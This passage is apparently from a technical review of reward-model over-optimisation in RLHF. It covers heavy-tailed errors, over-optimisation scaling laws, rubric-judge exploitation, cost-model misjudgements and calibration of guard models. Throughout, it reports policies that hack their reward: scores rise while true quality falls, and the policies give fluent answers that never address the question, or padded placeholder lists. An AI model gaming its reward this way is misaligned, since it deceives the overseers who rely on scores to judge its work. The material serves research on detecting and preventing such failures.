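Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely to protect against the reward model's errors when scores are heavy-tailed. Their theorem assumes that the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and that the score depends only on the finished text. Then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has a mean score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. If quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's as the divergence goes to zero.

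The proof constructs these policies by making very high scores slightly less rare. For example, suppose that for large t the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean score rises by about 15, and its KL divergence is roughly

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.16

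or 0.15 after a small correction for the other 99% of answers. With a threshold of a million and a rate of one answer in 100,000, the mean still rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If scores were normal with variance 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112. Nearly all the new policy's answers are the old policy's answers, so users would notice no improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's quality without limit.

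The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, so quality could still improve. But they expect little or no gain in quality from training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. A bounded score would rule out this kind of failure.

Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. With n = 1,000, an answer that the starting policy gives once in a billion tries will appear at most once in a million. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the mean score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

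Their experiments also show that a heavy tail can come from the choice of scale. They raised each score's absolute value to a power as high as 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the answers, but KL-penalised training on the transformed scores eventually produced answers that a stronger reward model rated much lower. They propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making a rare answer much more common.

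### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts both looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous because of an outlier.

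A direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's answers. The chatbot was astronomically unlikely to produce that sequence. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and gain only about 0.02 in mean score. By the usual bound for best-of-n, that much divergence is enough to pick the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers.

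This is decent evidence that the theorem's worst case did not apply to these two models. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers measured only the scores and had no measure of true quality to subtract from them. The search also covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Zhang, Li and colleagues say they had to create heavy tails artificially because widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

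However, light tails don't make high scores trustworthy. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as measured by a larger reward model, eventually fell as scores rose. If independent normal errors were the only problem, quality would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it most likely fell because errors depend on quality.

### Normal errors that depend on quality

Suppose a reward model for maths problems gives correct answers an average score of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. Both groups' scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. This could happen if the model scores standard correct solutions consistently but gives some confident wrong answers far too high a score. If half of all answers are correct, the share of correct answers at each score is as follows.

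| Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 6 | 2% |

No error here has a heavy tail, yet an answer at 6 is almost certainly wrong. The difference in averages dominates at moderate scores and the difference in spread dominates at extreme ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one as

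n ≈ e^((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

The formula gives about 7 for the example, and about 3,000 if the standard deviation for the wrong answers is 1.25. It is only a rough guide, especially for small n, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can greatly change the safe amount of selection.

The pattern seems common. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers to each problem in a collection that was mostly mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

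Gui and colleagues found fewer failures when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than average. More failures might have appeared if they had selected from more answers per prompt.

A scoring model can also do well on ordinary accuracy tests and still have this problem. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the model's ranking accuracy was 82.8%, but quality fell at large n because the worst answers had the most variable scores. In the most extreme of these simulations, best-of-n did worse than picking an answer at random.

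Kwa and colleagues give their own example of unbiased, light-tailed errors that depend on quality. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and only answers with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normally distributed with variance 4. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of answers above it approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because among the answers with errors, the better ones need a smaller error to reach a high score. The example still supports their point, since expected quality would rise without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

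Harmful answers could receive a disproportionate share of the lowest costs if their costs vary more than those of harmless answers, perhaps because some describe harmful acts in polite or technical language. The expert review by Pandit and colleagues does not show whether this happens, because it did not break errors down by cost.

### Why mistakes among the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which of a reward model's mistakes do the most damage in training. It starts from the known result that the ideal policy under KL-penalised training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

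They measure both quality and score as ranks from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's answers. Write u for an answer's rank by score and q(u) for its rank by true quality. The average quality after training is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. With β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the starting policy's answers makes up 63% of the trained policy's output. With β = 0.02, it makes up 99%, so scoring mistakes on the other answers hardly matter. The KL divergence depends only on β, so we can compare different kinds of mistake at the same divergence by holding β fixed.

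Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare two reward models. One, called "top c% wrong", ranks the best c% of answers in exactly the reverse order and all others correctly. The other, called "worst c% wrong", reverses only the worst c%. Their formula gives these average qualities, compared with 0.5 for the starting policy.

| β | KL divergence | No mistakes | Worst 50% wrong | Top 50% wrong | Worst 90% wrong | Top 10% wrong |
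|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of responses barely reduces the benefit of training, while reversing the ranking of the top half eventually removes nearly all of it. With strong optimisation, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly gives better results than one that ranks only the other nine tenths correctly. The opposite is true in the first two rows, where optimisation is weaker, so the importance of accuracy at the top depends on how hard the developer optimises.

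The theory treats scores as ranks, which real scores are not, and assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores. It therefore doesn't cover reward models that score the longer of two equally good answers higher.

An experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion. The researchers scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. They refined one set of rubrics by comparing pairs of good answers and another by comparing pairs of great ones. The table shows the share of pairs that each set ranked in the same order as GPT-4.1, with ties counted as mistakes. It also shows how often the policies trained on each set beat a fixed opponent.

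| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy, better answers | Accuracy, worse answers | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |

The great pairs made the rubrics more accurate on the better answers and slightly less accurate on the worse ones, and the resulting policies won more often. The differences are small, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. But in both rows, the scorer is much less accurate on the better answers, where strong optimisation depends on it most.

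Unlike with rewards, mistakes in how a cost model orders its lowest-cost answers matter little if those answers are all harmless. A harmful answer among them is a serious problem, because training to lower the cost will make that answer more common.

### Errors that random samples miss

A developer could estimate v by having people rate a random sample of the starting policy's answers, then use it to discount the trained policy's scores. The estimate would be accurate for the answers in the sample, but after training, the policy may often give answers that the sample almost certainly missed.

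Suppose one answer in a million gets a reward model score of 20 because it contains a certain phrase, while all other scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no such answer. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 would select one on about one prompt in a thousand. But the ideal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies the answer's probability by e^20, or about 485 million, and after rescaling, the phrase appears in 99% of its answers. A real training run may never reward the phrase, because the policy has to produce it first.

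The same problem arises when companies use predictive models to choose prices or treatments. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model has a very low average error on historical data but badly overestimates the benefit of an option that people rarely chose. An optimiser picks that option because of the overestimate. The low average error doesn't reveal the mistake, because the rare option contributed almost nothing to the average.

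A discount estimated before training therefore becomes unreliable once training starts, as Pan and colleagues' intervals do. Developers again need ratings of the trained policy's own answers, including those with the most extreme scores. For a policy with a mean cost of −12, people would need to read a sample of both its lowest-cost answers and those near zero, because a harmful answer that the cost model badly misjudges could score at either end.

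## What happened to quality when scores were pushed up

A policy's score can't show when further training has stopped improving its answers. To find that point, researchers need a second measure of quality that the training doesn't use, and they have to record both as the score rises.

Atari games provide a separate measure of quality because each game has its own score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the agent's game score fell sharply.

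Chatbots have no built-in score, so Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic checked one reward model against another in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later in training the model used to train the policy gave the policy's answers higher scores than the other model did. This test can miss errors that both models learned from the same labellers.

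### How to read an over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured the whole rise and fall of quality by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model had produced all the labels, its score counted as true quality, and the researchers could measure it as often as they liked.

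As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The researchers fitted one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and quality is the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. Quality rises faster at first when α is larger, and over-optimisation cancels the gains sooner when β is larger.

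For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The table shows both curves for invented values, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

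| d | KL divergence | Quality, best-of-n | Quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | – | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | – | 1.24 |
| 20 | 400 | – | 0.02 |

In this example, best-of-n gives the best quality with about 150 answers per prompt. With 22,000 answers, a quarter of the gain is lost. Losing all of it would take about 24 million answers, so few developers will ever see that happen with best-of-n, but a reinforcement learning run can reach that point just by continuing.

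The two columns also show why a KL divergence of 16 doesn't mean the same thing for both methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement and the same over-optimisation. When they plotted quality against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

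The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted quality well when they later tested it up to n = 60,000. They found no formula that fitted the small models' own scores well, and their extrapolations of those scores were too low at high KL divergence, where the policy had moved far from its starting point.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't help. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

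In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty didn't improve quality at any given KL divergence. It affected quality the same way as stopping the run early, and it widened the gap between score and quality. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The reinforcement learning formula also works for methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts, and the formula fits those verdicts with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

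### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, based on a similar experiment with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their small reward models have 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the small models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score for any number of answers.

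That peak rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons was reached by about 10,000.

The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for this exact formula. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained about as much of the variation in the peaks as a plain logarithm did (99.2% versus 99.0%). With noisy labels, the plain logarithm did slightly better. The proposed formula had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger models with noise-free labels.

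Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on how far optimisation can usefully go. In their theoretical model, the gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that point by at most 0.7, which is also the KL divergence that best-of-n adds when n doubles. So a developer who doubles the data can justify at most about twice as many draws.

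The researchers approximated reinforcement learning without training a policy, by giving more weight to the higher-scoring answers among the 8,192 they had already sampled. This method can't reveal flaws that would appear only in a trained policy's answers. Both gold-model studies also measure quality with a neural network, which scores the same answer the same way every time, as a person might not, so their values for α and β may not apply to human judgement.

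### Twelve runs with an uncapped score

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to cap the reward. For comparison, they trained policies on the uncapped score, using four base models and three reinforcement learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, use a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward the policy will get. The third, GRPO, has no critic and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

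The researchers measured quality as the win rate against the starting model, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table shows the results for the uncapped score.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Score hacking after about 10,000 examples | Score hacking, then collapse to a 40% win rate | Stable, with slight score hacking late on |
| Gemma2-9B | Score hacking, then collapse to a 0% win rate | Higher score without a higher win rate, then collapse to 0% | Slight score hacking late on |
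| Llama3.1-8B | Score hacking, then collapse | Stable | Score hacking, with the win rate falling from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | Gradual improvement | Stable, with little improvement | Improvement to an 84% win rate |

Score hacking and collapse look different in the training records. In the A2C run with Gemma2-2B, the average score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 between 15,000 and 17,000 examples while the win rate fell, which was score hacking. The score then dropped to about 1.7 as the policy collapsed. A developer who watched only the score would have noticed the collapse immediately but mistaken the score hacking for improvement.

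Fu and colleagues blame the collapses on the critic, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. This fits the table, since none of the four runs with GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed. But removing the critic didn't prevent score hacking. Llama3.1-8B showed it under GRPO but not under A2C.

The damage can be severe. In a separate PPO run with Gemma2-2B and a different dataset, the win rate on a public benchmark fell from 50%, the level for two equally good models, to 0.4% after one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for this run. Its average mark for the policy's answers on a second benchmark fell from 4.6 to 1.9 out of 10, and the answers more than doubled in length. The reward model had ordinary accuracy, ordering about 70% of test pairs correctly.

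The researchers also looked for when scores stopped predicting quality. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between the policy's score and the starting model's score into a probability that the policy's answer was better. This probability matched the win rate well up to about 0.8, a score gap of only 1.4, but the match weakened above that. A typical pair in human preference data has a gap of about that size, so the scores became unreliable soon after the policy's lead passed the range that such data covers well.

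These win rates come from language model judges, which may have their own biases. Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5-nano's verdicts and agreed with about 75% of them, slightly less often than they agreed with each other (78%). But the sample came from a policy trained with the capped reward, so it doesn't directly test the judge on hacked answers.

### Score hacking with a checklist

Rubrics seem harder to exploit than a reward model's single number. A rubric's score is the weighted share of criteria an answer meets, so it cannot exceed 100%, and anyone can read the criteria.

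In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics of this kind, with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

At first, both judges' scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Late in the run, the policy's score on the training prompts averaged 98%, even as the stronger judge's score was falling.

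The decline was steeper for science questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points within 600 steps. Models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters also peaked and then lost quality in both subjects.

Yang and colleagues point out that if Claude Sonnet 4.6 were always too harsh by the same amount, the whole curve would be lower but wouldn't bend downwards. They can't rule out that it got harsher as the policy's style changed. By step 600, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 48.7%. Measured against Claude, the stronger judge, GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were nearly all in the policy's favour. It wrongly accepted 41.5% of all the criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%.

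### Runs in which quality kept rising

Qwen3-4B is the obvious exception in Fu and colleagues' results. They suggest that it was less sensitive to how they handled the reward because its earlier training had already given it reasoning ability, but they didn't test this. Learning rates and the amount of data can't explain why it did better than Llama3.1-8B under PPO, because both were the same in the two runs. The researchers built a separate reward model from each base model, so Qwen's may have been harder to exploit.

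The Qwen runs were also short, at about 4,300 examples each. Qwen was more robust than Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, which failed under PPO well within that number, but it might still have failed in a longer run. Gemma2-2B's score hacking under PPO only became visible after about 10,000 examples, so at 4,300 it would have looked as good as Qwen.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same settings and rubrics each time, changing only the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Yang and colleagues also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used a panel of three leading models from different companies as a reference. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and the strong judge 92%.

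At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its training judge and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, which was nine points more accurate, the score was still rising when training ended. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that a reward model's accuracy matters more than how a developer achieves it. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their mix of size and data.

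Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from its starting point. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the starting point on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubrics, it rated the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Even the best of the four trained policies, the science policy trained with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons against its own starting point when the panel had no rubrics.

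A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. HealthBench's rubrics have a similar imbalance, so the rising HealthBench score wasn't fully independent evidence of quality.

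The judges without rubrics may have disliked long answers more than a patient or doctor would, and no people took part in this comparison. But a dislike of length doesn't easily explain the lower accuracy ratings, and the researchers separately found that the number of incorrect claims rose during training. The strong-judge runs therefore avoided one kind of score hacking, in which the policy exploits the judge's mistakes, but it would be an overstatement to call them free of score hacking altogether.

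Changing the rubric during training also reduces the decline. Yang and colleagues left out a random half of the criteria at each step, so no shortcut earned a reward every time. The quality of the 8-billion-parameter science policy then fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Nearly all their results come from single runs, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without running a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks while the policy is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near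 the end. But the difference kept shrinking in the strong-judge runs, so it did not reveal the problems that appeared when the panel judged without rubrics.

### What high-scoring answers look like

Fu and colleagues print two answers from policies that had learned to exploit their reward models. In the first, a user wants slides for a talk about computer chips in aerospace and defence. The policy scatters technical words through meaningless sentences about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads". In the second, a user asks how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compare. The policy praises Caribbean beaches, snorkelling and golf at length but never compares the prices.

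The second answer is probably the more dangerous kind, because it is fluent and on topic, and a hurried labeller might approve it. Anyone can see that the first is nonsense, and a detector for unlikely wording would probably flag it.

Late in training, Yang and colleagues' rubric-trained policy instead wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure without adding much content. Every answer it gave to the science questions at that stage reached the length limit.

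Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge marked a criterion as met and the whole panel marked it as unmet. In a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. A criterion might require a drug's dose and its main side effect, and a weak judge would accept an answer that gave only the dose. In another fifth of the cases, the answer was merely on the right topic. Both judges made almost the same mix of mistakes, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

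*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* covers the simplest extreme case, one-token answers. It reports that models trained for similar purposes scored these answers very differently and tended to overrate common tokens. An answer that one model scores near the top may therefore score much lower on another.

### Alarming words and harm costs

Cost models can also make the opposite mistake and score harmless answers as harmful. Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores depend more on alarming words than on what an answer means. In one of their examples, a user asks how to get sensitive information from government databases by social engineering (tricking people into giving it away). The answer refuses, calls the practice "dangerous and unethical", and suggests learning about the relevant laws. Human reviewers labelled it safe, but the cost model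 scored it 0.70, and a score above zero means unsafe.

The paper gives several similar cases, which the table lists with one answer that reviewers did consider unsafe.

| Answer | Human label | Safe RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how forensic laboratories detect poison | Safe | 0.598 |
| Refuses to help with social engineering | Safe | 0.700 |
| Explains how deepfake videos work and how to detect them | Safe | 0.719 |
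| Tells a novelist that nobody can pick a lock without a lockpick | Safe | 0.800 |
| Suggests ways to smuggle information past surveillance, for a story | Unsafe | 0.839 |

These examples don't prove that particular words caused the high scores. Pandit and colleagues developed a rival cost model and chose the examples to illustrate a weakness in the old one. A proper test would replace "dangerous" with a milder word, leave everything else unchanged, and score the answer again. The cost model's input also includes the user's request, so its mention of government databases could have raised the score regardless of the answer.

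A misplaced zero could explain the examples equally well. The model correctly scored the unsafe answer higher than all four safe ones in the table. If every score were too high by the same amount, the model would label nearly every answer unsafe, with or without alarming words.

A larger test had a similar result. On 1,000 labelled examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues report that the cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also called 422 of the 466 safe ones unsafe. The sign of its score was right only 57.8% of the time, compared with the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues reported for their unified model. A different model version or a mistake in applying the threshold could account for part of the difference. The result also doesn't support Pandit and colleagues' related claim that harmful answers can escape detection by avoiding alarming words.

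The XSTest results suggest that refusals are a particular problem. On the benchmark's 200 harmful prompts, human judges counted 179 correct refusals by the Safe RLHF policy, but its cost model's scores gave only 14. The model apparently scored most refusals as unsafe, even though the policy should learn to refuse harmful requests.

Such errors affect the policies that developers train. Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each cost model using the original Safe RLHF training objective, then tested them on 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People judged 47% of answers both safe and helpful with the old cost model, and 64.5% with the new one. The new model was trained on different data and uses no rankings, so its lower sensitivity to words is only one possible reason.

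Pushing costs down too hard can also make a policy unhelpful. When Pandit and colleagues raised the weight on their own safety penalty to 30, all the policy's answers fell on the safe side of the threshold, but the reward model gave many of them low helpfulness scores. In the expert review of answers that the Safe RLHF cost model had called safe, reviewers confirmed 86 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers as safe and found 79 of those helpful, so few were empty refusals. But the results aren't broken down by cost, so they don't show whether answers near −12 were more or less helpful than answers near −1.

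## Turning scores into probabilities that can be checked

To check a score, an evaluator first has to convert it into the probability of something people can observe. A harm cost of −12 cannot be right or wrong by itself, because nobody can observe a harm of −12. If the evaluator converts it into a claim such as "one in a hundred answers like this is harmful", people can test that claim by labelling a few hundred such answers.

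### Two predictions to test

The natural prediction from a reward model is that one answer beats another, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between their scores into the probability of that. For a cost model with a labelled zero, the prediction is that an answer is harmful, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−C)), where C is the answer's cost score.

A model is calibrated for a prediction if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a reward model is calibrated, people prefer answer A in 70% of the comparisons where the model gives A a 70% chance of winning. The same must hold at 20%, 95% and every other value. For harm, one in 50 of the answers given a 2% probability of being harmful must be harmful.

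Success at predicting which of two answers people prefer doesn't carry over to predicting whether a single answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, took a public reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and applied the logistic function to its scores for single answers, as if the result were the probability that the answer was correct. This gave a probability of 0.90, while the share of answers that were correct was 0.47. The gap is unsurprising because comparisons don't set a zero point for the scores. It tells us little about how well the model orders two answers to the same prompt.

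### Bins, averages and the top of the scale

Evaluators sort predictions into bins because two answers rarely get exactly the same probability. The table shows an invented test of a reward model on 1,000 comparisons, each between a policy's answer and a reference answer.

| Average stated chance of winning | Comparisons | Actual wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 54% | 1 point |
| 65% | 300 | 66% | 1 point |
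| 75% | 200 | 73% | 2 points |
| 85% | 75 | 84% | 1 point |
| 97% | 25 | 60% | 37 points |

A reliability diagram plots the third column against the first. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. Here four points lie almost on the diagonal and the fifth is far below it.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

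ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |stated − actual|

In the example, the average gap is 2.1%, which looks excellent even though the top bin is off by 37 points, because that bin holds only one comparison in 40 and adds less than one point to the average. The bin's small size doesn't explain its gap. With 15 wins in 25 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 39% to 79%, which excludes the predicted rate.

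Those 25 comparisons are few, but they matter because training against the reward model moves the policy's answers towards the top bin. If half of all comparisons ended up there and nothing else changed, the ECE would rise from 2% to 19%.

A model can also get a low ECE when its predictions carry no information about individual answers. The policy's answer won 63.8% of the comparisons, so a model that predicted 63.8% every time would put all its predictions in one bin and get an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out this weakness in binned measures in general.

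The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The constant prediction scores 0.231. The model in the table scores 0.226 if every prediction equals its bin's average, which makes it only slightly more informative than the constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) explains that the expected Brier score splits into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, a term that depends only on how predictable the outcomes are, and a credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones, which is zero for the constant prediction.

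The bad top bin also has little effect on the Brier score. Correcting that bin's probabilities from 97% to 60% would improve the score only from 0.226 to 0.222. An evaluator who cares about extreme scores has to look at the extreme bins directly or report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends considering that measure when large errors would have serious consequences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) instead reports how often a safety classifier gives a wrong verdict with more than 90% confidence.

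Averages hide large errors in real safety classifiers too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares language models used as content moderators. The model with the lowest overall ECE, OLMo-2-7B, also missed the largest share of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged too many items, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones.

Overconfidence is an old problem in this field. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to mark text as safe or unsafe. On answers from the Safe RLHF test set, their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 9.4% to 30.9%. In another test, several of the models gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

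### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A model can rank inputs well and still give bad probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested one guard model on prompt injection attempts. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input 97% of the time, yet the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.47. When the ranking is right and only the probabilities are wrong, a developer can keep the model and map its scores to new probabilities.

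Platt scaling does this by fitting two numbers, a and b, to a set of labelled answers:

p = σ(a × s + b)

where s is the score and σ is the logistic function. A value of a below 1 pulls overconfident probabilities towards the middle, and b shifts the point at which the probability is one half. For score gaps, b is normally zero, because swapping the two answers has to turn p into 1 − p.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function to the labels and merges neighbouring steps where the data violate that assumption. If answers with a cost of −5 were harmful 6% of the time and the same number of answers at −3 were harmful 4% of the time, it would assign 5% to both. It can fit shapes that a logistic curve can't, but Roitman warns that it needs more labels.

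Suppose a developer labels 100 answers at each of six costs and finds these numbers of harmful ones.

| Cost | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in 100 | 5 | 14 | 35 | 65 | 86 | 95 |

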